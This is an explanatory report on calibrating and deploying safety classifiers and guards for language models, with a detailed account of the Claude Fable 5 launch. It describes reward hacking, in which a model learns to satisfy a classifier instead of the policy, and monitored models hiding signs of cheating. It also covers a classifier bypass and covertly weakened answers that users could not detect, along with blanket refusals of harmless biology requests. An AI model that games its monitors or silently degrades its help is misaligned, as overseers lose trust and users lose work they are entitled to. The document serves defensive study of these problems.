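One part of the loss rewards the model for predicting the text better under the correct label than under the wrong one. A second part rewards it for predicting the text well under the correct label, regardless of how well it does under the wrong one. Without the second part, the model could predict the text badly under both labels as long as it did worse under the wrong one.

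LLaDA-Guard can draw evidence from every word, so one alarming phrase should influence it less than it would a guard that learns to output only a verdict. The researchers tested this by placing a harmful phrase at different positions in a prompt padded with irrelevant text. LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its best level wherever the phrase appeared, while several other guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt.

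LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven datasets was 0.0875. That is only slightly better than Llama Guard 3's, but Llama Guard 3 was less accurate:

| Guard | Average ECE | F1 | False alarms on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 84.9 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 78.1 | 5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 84.8 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 82.8 | 20% |

LLaDA-Guard combines good accuracy with relatively good calibration. Qwen3Guard had slightly better ranking quality, so an operator who sets thresholds by refusal rate might prefer it. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the guards have different base models and training data.

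With three selections for each of two labels, the method needs six rounds of prediction for one verdict. The score also depends on which words the guard happens to hide, so a text close to the threshold could get a different verdict on another run.

### Training the protected model instead

Developers sometimes train a chatbot to write answers that its safety classifier will not block. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this tends to produce answers just below the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers for being far from the threshold on either side:

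reward = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a separate model's rating of the answer's helpfulness, and t is the safety classifier's score. An answer with a score of 0.45 earns 0.05 from the second term, while scores of 0.02 and 0.98 both earn 0.48. An openly harmful answer can therefore earn as much from this term as a plainly harmless one, on the reasoning that the classifier can easily block it. A model trained this way is meant to run with the classifier filtering its answers and could be more dangerous without it.

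Ball and Haupt justify the reward with a short proof. Suppose that as an answer's score rises, the value of blocking it never falls and the value of showing it never rises. Suppose also that the operator sets the threshold where the two values are equal. The system shows answers below the threshold and blocks those above it, so in both cases its value either rises or stays the same as the score moves away from the threshold. The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold.

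The researchers trained four models with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, using 7,880 prompts that included jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests. GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training, then rated what each system showed the user. A blocked answer received the best possible rating for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness.

| Model | Answers to jailbreaks scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, before / after | Harmfulness, before / after | Change in helpfulness |
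|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% / 97% | 0.27 / 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% / 97% | 0.19 / 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% / 100% | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% / 97% | 0.07 / 0.04 | +0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. The changes in helpfulness for the two larger Qwen models were small enough to be due to chance. In another test, Ball and Haupt removed the helpfulness rating from the reward, and both measures still improved for every model except the smallest.

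### Satisfying the classifier instead of the policy

Boundary Guidance may teach a model to satisfy the classifier without following the policy, because the distance term depends on the policy only through the classifier's score. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.45, so the system shows it to the user. Rewording it to score 0.40 increases the reward, while making its harm slightly more obvious, so that it scores 0.50, reduces the reward. Small changes that increase the reward therefore lead towards a harmful answer that the classifier confidently passes.

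The proof does not rule this out. It takes the value of each score as fixed for a given way of generating answers, but training changes how the model generates them. A score of 0.02 might be a reliable sign of harmless content before training and a much weaker one afterwards. Ball and Haupt cite a 2025 study in which Baker and others found that one model could monitor another's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but warned that too much optimisation pressure can lead the monitored model to hide those signs.

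GPT-4.1's ratings are evidence against the objection, at least for these four models. If the models had mainly learned to get harmful answers past Llama Guard 2, more of those answers would have reached GPT-4.1, and the harmfulness ratings should have risen. But the ratings could have fallen because the models gave more openly harmful answers, which the classifier then blocked. That drop could hide a smaller rise in confident misses. GPT-4.1 may also miss some of the same harmful answers as Llama Guard 2. The models trained for only one pass through the prompts, with answers of at most 96 tokens, so longer training might expose weaknesses that this experiment did not.

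A more direct test would have people who know the policy label answers from before and after training that score below 0.1. If a larger share of them is harmful after training, the model is learning to exploit the classifier. A second classifier not used in training could label the answers more cheaply but less reliably.

Even if the model does not learn to exploit the classifier, an operator would have to adjust the rest of the system. After training, at most 3% of the answers to jailbreaks scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so reviewers who see only middling scores would receive very few of these answers. A temperature chosen for the old answers might also not suit the new ones, so the operator would need fresh labels to choose it again.

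## Deciding when a classifier should abstain

A system that can abstain can allow a request, block it or pass it to a reviewer. Reviews take time and money, so the operator needs to know which requests are worth reviewing. If the score is a true probability, the operator can work this out from the harm a miss or a false alarm would do and the cost of a review.

### The review band

Rabanser traces the abstention rule to a 1957 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, a correct decision has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a fixed penalty c. A decision made with confidence q is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected penalty is also 1 − q. Abstaining has the lower penalty when q is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.8.

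A safety classifier needs separate costs for its two kinds of error, because a miss usually does more damage than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review. If reviewers never make mistakes, the expected costs are:

allow: p × M

block: (1 − p) × F

review: R

Review is the cheapest option when R is less than both of the other costs, which gives a band of probabilities:

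R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 2, the band runs from 0.02 to 0.80.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | Review |
| 0.70 | 70 | 3 | 2 | Review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | Block |

Without reviewers, the operator would block a request when blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing it. The two losses are equal at p = F / (M + F), which is 10/110, or about 0.09. The review band extends 0.07 below this threshold and 0.71 above it. Even at a risk of 0.70, blocking a request has a higher expected loss than reviewing it. An operator who reviewed only scores within 0.05 of the threshold would leave out most of the band.

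The expected cost of the better automatic decision peaks at about 9.1, when the risk is 0.09. A review that cost more than that would never be worthwhile. Reviews also save the most at this risk, so reviewers who can't handle the whole band should start with the cases closest to it. Treating each review as if it cost more would narrow the band. At a cost of 5, for example, it would run from 0.05 to 0.50.

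The lower limit of the band depends heavily on the loss from a miss, which is hard to estimate. If that loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the band would begin at 0.0002.

The limits also refer to probabilities in the operator's own traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, but the classifier's scores are calibrated on a test set that is half harmful. By the base-rate formula given earlier, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a risk of about 0.02, and a score of 0.9997 to about 0.80. An operator who applied limits of 0.02 and 0.80 to the uncorrected scores would block requests with a risk as low as 0.4%.

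### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a request has a true risk of 0.10 but an overconfident classifier gives it a score of 0.01. The system allows it at an expected loss of 10, compared with 2 for a review. For 1,000 such requests, the operator can expect 100 misses and a total loss of 10,000, compared with 2,000 for reviewing them all.

Overconfidence does less damage at the upper end of the abstention band than at the lower end. If a request has a true risk of 0.60 but scores 0.90, the system blocks it, for an expected loss of 4 instead of the 2 from abstaining.

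Scores that are too high waste reviewers' time. Allowing a request with a true risk of 0.001 has an expected loss of 0.1, but a score of 0.03 would send it to a reviewer, at a loss of 2. The loss is small for one request, but ordinary traffic may contain many like it. Pham and colleagues describe both problems in guards that block, pass or defer. Every public guard they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.30 on at least one input format it had not trained on.

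If the classifier is overconfident by the same factor throughout, a temperature of about 2.1 corrects the decisions by raising a score of 0.01 to 0.10. The operator could instead keep the original scores and review every request scored from 0.0003 to 0.95, which would select the same cases. Either way, the operator has to know the true risk at the edges of the review band. Labelling 200 requests near the lower edge would give a rough check, since about 4 should be harmful if the risk there is 2%, and about 20 if it is 10%.

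Neither change improves the ranking, which determines how many errors a given amount of review can catch.

### How well confidence picks out errors

Hu measured how much the error rate on the Safety-Flag benchmark falls when a system keeps only its most confident verdicts. The last column, calculated from Hu's figures, shows the share of all errors that fell in the less confident half of verdicts. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, that share would be 50%.

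| Model | Error, all cases | Error, most confident 80% | Error, most confident 50% | Errors in the less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

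Choosing cases for review by low confidence worked better than choosing them at random for every model, but review would help some models far more than others. Sending the least confident half of cases to reviewers would roughly halve Gemma's error rate on the rest, but OLMo would still be wrong on almost a quarter of the cases it kept. If reviewers could check only the least confident fifth, they would catch 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but 28% of OLMo's.

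Part of OLMo's problem is that the same confidence level corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of content. When Hu removed the less confident half of each benchmark separately, instead of using one cut-off for all of them, OLMo's error rate on the remaining cases fell to 19.3%. With a common cut-off, many of the harmful BeaverTails items that OLMo missed could go unreviewed. An operator may therefore do better with separate cut-offs for different kinds of content. For Gemma, the two methods differed by only one percentage point.

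Asking the model the same question several times measured its confidence much less well than reading its probabilities. Hu generated five answers per item and used their agreement to measure confidence. For Gemma, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.163 with this method, 0.097 with written confidence ratings and 0.082 with the model's probabilities. Five answers with two options can produce only three levels of agreement, so many items receive the same confidence score.

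Each of the six models was wrong on fewer than half of the items, so a perfect ranking would have put every error in the reviewed half. Rabanser divides the gap between actual and perfect selection into five parts: unavoidable uncertainty in the data, the model's limited ability, errors in ranking, chance variation in small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. A larger model can reduce the part due to limited ability. Using information that the original confidence score leaves out may reduce ranking errors.

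### Predicting errors from several signals

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict whether a moderator's verdict is correct. The moderator is a general-purpose language model that must answer with one of four digits:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The content does not belong to the category |
| 1 | It does |
| 2 | The evidence is inconclusive |
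| 3 | The definition is inconclusive |

The third answer is for cases with missing evidence, such as a video without a transcript or an ambiguous image. The fourth is for content that the guidelines don't cover or give conflicting guidance on. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear definitions to improve the policy. Their tests show that these answers help predict errors, but don't show that the moderator identifies the right cause.

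The error predictor also uses the moderator's written confidence and several measures of its probabilities, such as the gap between its two most likely answers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the verdict is correct. It learns the weights from verdicts labelled correct or incorrect, about 3,500 for the text dataset. The researchers left out measures taken from written reasoning because reasoning made the moderator more confident and worse calibrated.

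They compared methods using this formula, in which "trusted" means that nobody reviews the verdict:

cost = c_error × wrong verdicts trusted + (c_review − c_error) × wrong verdicts reviewed + c_review × correct verdicts reviewed

A review costs 64% as much as an error, based on reviewers' pay and the estimated loss of customers. On OpenAI's moderation data, the predictor reduced gpt-4o-mini's cost to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. The best simple rule, which sent verdicts for review when the two most likely answers had similar probabilities, cost $132.

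The $38 is a net figure, not the total spent. The formula subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, even though that error no longer costs anything. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the total. The test set contained 150 errors, so a cost of $127 means about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review.

| Method | Reviews | Errors caught (estimate) | Net cost | Total cost (estimate) |
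|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple rule | 331 | 103 | $132 | $219 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | 100 | $38 | $123 |

The predictor caught about as many errors as the simple rule with fewer than half the reviews, but it saved almost nothing compared with having no reviewers. Under Chow's rule, a review that costs 0.64 times as much as an error is worthwhile only if the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the reviewed verdicts were wrong, only slightly above that threshold. The formula counts each avoided error twice, which makes review look worthwhile at 32%. The same predictor could save far more in the earlier example, where a review costs only a fiftieth as much as a miss.

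For gpt-4o, most of the predictor's improvement over simple rules probably came from a better choice of cut-off rather than better ranking. The chance that a random correct verdict ranked above a random wrong one was 90.5% with the best simple measure and 90.6% with the predictor, but the net cost fell from $74 to $51 and the number of reviews from 275 to 151.

The results were also less consistent on a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The predictor lowered gpt-4o-mini's net cost from $37 to $22 but did not reduce it for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.2-11B. For Qwen3-32B, the net cost was $47 with the predictor, compared with $42 for trusting every verdict.

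### Checking a guard from outside

Some commercial guards return only a verdict, and privacy rules may forbid people from reading the traffic. For such cases, Faulkner and colleagues trained outside models that use only the input and the guard's verdict to estimate whether the verdict is correct. Because the verdict can only be "safe" or "harmful", predicting that "safe" is wrong amounts to predicting "harmful". The outside model is in effect a second classifier, and the system abstains where the two seem to disagree.

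The researchers held out each of their 13 datasets in turn and trained on the other 12. Qwen3Guard alone was wrong on about a third of cases. With a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the outside model, they could keep about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts at a 10% error rate, or 60% at a 20% error rate. The outside model helps, but at a 10% error rate the operator would still have to send nearly two thirds of cases elsewhere.

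A version for stricter privacy rules did much worse. Here, even the outside model can't read the input and receives only a string of noisy bits derived from it. At an error rate of 10%, this version could keep 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of Qwen3Guard's.

The outside models' probabilities were badly calibrated on datasets they had not seen. The lowest ECE for any combination of outside model and guard was 0.206, so an operator can't safely use these probabilities in the cost rule. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off from measured error rates instead, but they used the test labels to find the cut-offs for 10% and 20% error. An operator who isn't allowed to label real traffic would not know which cut-off gives a 10% error rate on that traffic.

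### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a cut-off from a labelled sample and guarantee a limit on errors without requiring calibrated scores. The sample and the new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the combined cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same traffic meet this condition.

*CORA* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that operate mobile phones. The system carries out an action automatically if its score is no higher than a threshold τ. Let n be the size of the labelled sample, h(τ) the number of harmful actions in it that score τ or lower, and α the error limit. The method chooses the highest threshold for which:

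(h(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions in the sample, because (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next action as harmful and allowed. With fewer than 99 labelled actions, no threshold meets a 1% limit, so the system would carry out no actions automatically.

This limit applies to harmful actions the system carries out as a share of all actions, including those it sends to review. *CORA* describes the result as keeping harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. If the system carried out only a fifth of all actions automatically, up to 5% of those could be harmful. And if only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the guarantee adds no protection, because allowing everything already satisfies a 1% limit.

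*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws a similar distinction for methods that return a set of possible answers. Suppose a method guarantees that the set contains the right label 95% of the time, and the system abstains whenever the set contains both "safe" and "harmful". If it abstains in 60% of cases, all the errors fall in the remaining 40%, where the error rate could be 12.5%.

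To limit errors among accepted verdicts, an operator can count the errors above a confidence cut-off in a labelled sample and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this approach to decide when a simple model can replace a more accurate one. If 300 accepted cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below 0.76% with 90% confidence. If the operator allows an error rate of up to 10%, the 300 cases could contain about 22 errors. If no cut-off meets the operator's limit, the system accepts no verdicts.

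An operator who starts with a strict cut-off and relaxes it until the test fails preserves the 90% guarantee. Uddin and colleagues instead start with the loosest cut-off and stop at the first that passes. This gives the test several chances to pass by luck, so the real confidence may be lower than stated.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

The guarantee from the formula in *CORA* holds on average over all possible samples, so a particular sample can produce a threshold that breaks the limit. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), a threshold chosen from 112 harmless videos, with a limit of 1%, flagged 3.5% of harmless videos in testing. With so few examples, the method has to put the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The chance that the true rate then exceeds 1% is 0.99^112, or about 32%. A second model cleared all of the harmless videos,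 so the extra flags only added computing time.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares this kind of guarantee, which holds on average, with a stricter one that must hold for a chosen share of possible samples, such as 90%. At 90%, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% requires at least 230 harmless examples, even if none triggers an alarm. The average guarantee requires only 99. The stricter method also sets a threshold that is harder to trigger, so it catches fewer unsafe conversations.

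The study applies both methods to whole conversations. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold, and a harmless conversation in the sample counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any point. The threshold therefore accounts for repeated scoring, unlike one chosen for finished answers.

### Why poor calibration doesn't break the guarantee

A conformal threshold depends on the labels in the sample and the order of the scores. Halving every score would halve the threshold and leave the system's decisions unchanged. Uddin and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 when it is right only 70% of the time. The method compensates by moving the threshold to a more extreme value, such as 0.95.

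An uninformative classifier reduces coverage, the share of cases that the system decides automatically. Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate among accepted verdicts. Going by Hu's results, Gemma could decide at least half of the Safety-Flag items automatically, while OLMo would have to abstain on far more than half. Both could meet the limit, but OLMo would leave much more work for reviewers.

Most of this loss comes from poor ranking, not miscalibration. When Uddin and colleagues corrected their model's probabilities, its ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.06, but coverage changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The correction mainly made the choice of threshold more stable, because an extreme threshold depends on few examples.

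A valid threshold can also miss a lot of harm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Llama Guard kept false alarms within the chosen limits on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, but caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. On another dataset, a classifier trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly all the unsafe ones with the same method.

### When new inputs differ from the sample

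A conformal guarantee fails when new inputs no longer resemble the labelled sample. Attackers cause this deliberately by tailoring their wording to the threshold. Ordinary changes can have the same effect, such as an influx of users who write in another language or a new feature that adds documents to prompts. The operator may not notice, because the system keeps applying the old threshold and nothing in its output shows that the error rate has risen.

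One possible repair is to give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. Leong (2026) tested this on four classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The weights came from a simple model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones using each classifier's internal representation of the text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly. Every old example then looked equally unlike the new inputs and got the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect, and the procedure gave no warning of this.

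Reducing each representation to 32 numbers before calculating the weights increased how often the method's set of labels contained the right one on inputs from a later period, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't repeat this measurement for other kinds of change. Because the weights are only estimates, the method no longer has a guarantee.

The operator can look for signs that the traffic has changed. Leong's monitor compares recent scores with scores from a reference period and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the changes in the experiment, after an average of about 40 requests when it compared 100 scores at a time. The test was fairly easy, since the reference inputs were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic unless the monitor was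 recalibrated on it. A few disguised attacks with ordinary-looking scores would barely change the distribution, so the monitor would probably miss them.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also focuses on detecting change. Its method looks for signs that jailbreaks are coming from a source missing from the labelled data. Adjusting the threshold for a known change would not reveal such a source. After an alarm from either kind of monitor, the operator still needs labels from the new traffic to choose a threshold that restores the guarantee.

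## What happens to borderline cases in deployed systems

When a classifier flags a request or leaves it unresolved, the system can refuse, hand the request to a less capable model, answer without the dangerous detail, wait for a human reviewer, or reserve full answers for verified professionals. These options differ in who bears the consequences of a false alarm and in what someone with harmful intent can still get.

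| Destination | Who bears the cost of a false alarm | What a harmful request can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user, who gets no answer | A full answer if the classifier misses it |
| Less capable model (fallback) | The user, who gets a weaker answer | A full answer if missed, the weaker model's help if caught |
| Partial answer | The user, who may need the missing detail | General information, or more if the model misjudges what is dangerous |
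| Human reviewer | The user, who waits, and the operator, who pays | A full answer if the reviewer errs |
| Verified access | Professionals who cannot get verified | Full capabilities for anyone who misuses a verified account |

### How a fallback changes the threshold

The cost rule in the previous section compared allowing, blocking and reviewing a request. A fallback has costs of its own. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, m the harm the weaker model would do by answering a harmful request, and f what a harmless user loses by getting the weaker answer:

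fallback: p × m + (1 − p) × f

Suppose, as before, that a miss costs 100 and a wrongful refusal costs 10. Suppose also that m is 5 and f is 2.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Refuse | Fall back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2.0 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2.2 | Fall back |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 3.5 | Fall back |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 4.7 | Refuse |

The fallback has the lowest expected loss when the risk is between about 0.02 and 0.62. Without it, the operator would start refusing at 0.09. A milder intervention therefore justifies a lower threshold, because each false alarm does less harm even though there are more of them.

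Falling back to the weaker model only works if that model is much less dangerous. If m were 40 instead of 5, the fallback would have the lowest expected loss only between about 0.03 and 0.17.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers), Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

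Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers conservatively to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In biology, it went beyond a cautious threshold and blocked almost all queries at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company did this knowingly, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

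The same false alarm could affect users differently depending on how they reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback was automatic. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers using the programming interface (API) had to request it in every call. If they forgot, the false alarm led to a refusal. Even an application that requested the fallback in its main route could fail when a user pressed a "retry" button, because that button might build its own request without the fallback.

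A classifier could also fire partway through an answer. With the API's built-in fallback, the user kept the text already written and Opus 4.8 continued from there. Users with harmless requests therefore didn't lose the partial answer, but any harmful text written before the classifier fired also stayed visible.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services, as well as the user's message. A harmless question can therefore trigger a fallback because of a web page the model opened to answer it.

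### Sessions, requests and subjects

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged must be lower if most sessions are long. For example, if each session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain exactly one flagged request, only 0.25% of requests are flagged.

After a flagged request switches a conversation to the Opus model, the conversation stays there unless the user changes it back. If the flagged request is equally likely to come at any point in the session, Opus answers about half of the requests in an affected session. That is about 2.6% of all requests, ten times the share that the classifiers flagged. These figures can't be compared with the 0.05% refusal rate of the earlier constitutional classifiers, which is a share of exchanges.

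The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluator.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions as a fallback and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least that share of the exam. By contrast, more than 95% of ordinary sessions had no fallback.

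The comparison also shows how much it matters where flagged requests go. Fable 5 ranked second on this test when they went to the fallback model, but 94th when the same classifiers triggered refusals instead. A harmless user who asks exam questions loses little from a false alarm if Opus 4.8 can answer them correctly.

Refusals and fallbacks may affect harder tasks more. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The difference is only a rough estimate of how much a fallback lowers the pass rate, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

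Rerouting also made it hard to tell which model a test had measured. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and included the answers from Opus 4.8 in a blended score. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators who looked only at the answers could attribute the weaker model's answers to Fable 5.

### Hidden limits on AI development work

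A fourth set of safeguards initially operated without notifying users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5. It described "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. The model would still answer these requests, but less well.

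Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company argued that enforcing its terms this way avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break them. Researchers objected that users could receive deliberately weakened answers without being able to tell. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and called the limits on AI development the damaging part.

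Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and said users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. According to the June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these requests now fall back to an Opus model.

Hidden limits make false alarms harder to correct. Suppose a third of the affected requests were harmless. If the fallback were visible, the users who sent them could rephrase the question, choose another model or complain. Many users who didn't know about the limit would instead blame the model or act on a poor answer, and Anthropic would receive few reports it could use to measure the error rate.

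### The suspension and a stricter classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The company says it suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that they returned on July 1.

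Anthropic described the bypass as a borderline case. It got through the safety margin, which consists of mostly harmless requests, but did not reach the dangerous capabilities behind it. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. If those results hold, the bypass gave an attacker little that the fallback model would not have provided.

Anthropic considered the miss minor but still trained a new classifier. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affected many programmers. The government had evidently judged the miss differently, so when operators estimate the harm from a miss, they may have to include the reaction of regulators.

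### Changes to the classifiers from August to September 2026

On August 7, Anthropic announced that in testing, a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. Everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now reach Fable 5 much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

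Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If, for example, 800 of 1,000 earlier fallbacks were harmless elementary questions and 200 concerned research, cutting all of them by 85% would leave 150. Cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 320 (120 elementary and 200 research), an overall reduction of 68%.

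Neither description gives a miss rate. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers for harmful research and for dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But a fall in fallbacks alone can't show that the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks.

Fable 5.1, released in September, also changed the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's announcement says both that they block 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. It attributes part of the change to a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Under the old policy, the classifiers were meant to catch those searches, so catching them was not a false positive. If vulnerability searches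 accounted for half of the eliminated interventions, only the other half would come from fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the new policy allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often offensive. This distinction relies on something the classifier can observe in the request, unlike a rule based on the user's intention. The policy also blocks defenders who have only the compiled program.

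Fable 5.1's classifiers kept a wide safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and they remained more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. They fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company treats Fable 5.1's performance on such tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In the cost formula above, m is then roughly the harm Opus 4.8 could do.

After these changes, by autumn 2026, biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's help page. Anthropic tells users there to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

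### Partial answers at OpenAI and monitoring at Google

A system can give a partial answer instead of deciding whether the whole request is harmful. The security analyst who asks how captured malware spreads could get an explanation of the general mechanism and ways to contain the malware, but no working code. This would probably be enough for a student but might not be for the analyst. An attacker could also ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time and assemble them.

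OpenAI introduced its version of this approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training mainly taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead, rewarding helpfulness and penalising policy violations, with heavier penalties for more serious ones. This suits borderline requests because the model can be useful without correctly guessing the user's intention. But it also relies on the model's own judgement, which a jailbreak may corrupt.

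OpenAI has therefore combined it with separate monitoring. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes two tiers for biology. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines whether the answer falls into a dangerous category. As in Anthropic's cascade, a false alarm at the first tier only adds computing time.

Kramár and colleagues at Google, whose probes for Gemini appeared earlier, also studied two-step detection. They found that combining a probe with a prompted language model detected misuse with good accuracy and little computation, but they did not address what the user should receive afterwards.

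Fable 5's original limits on AI development work also produced partial answers. Users can look elsewhere if they are told what a partial answer leaves out, but Fable's answers appeared to be the model's best effort.

### What human reviewers can handle

Human reviewers can use information that a classifier lacks, such as an account's history or a customer's explanation, but they are slow. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the first stage of Anthropic's cascade escalated 55,000. At two minutes each, reviewing all of these would take about 1,800 hours, while reviewing only the 500 that the full system refused would take about 17. Reviewers for a large service can usually check only what is left after several automatic stages, and few chatbot users will wait for a review.

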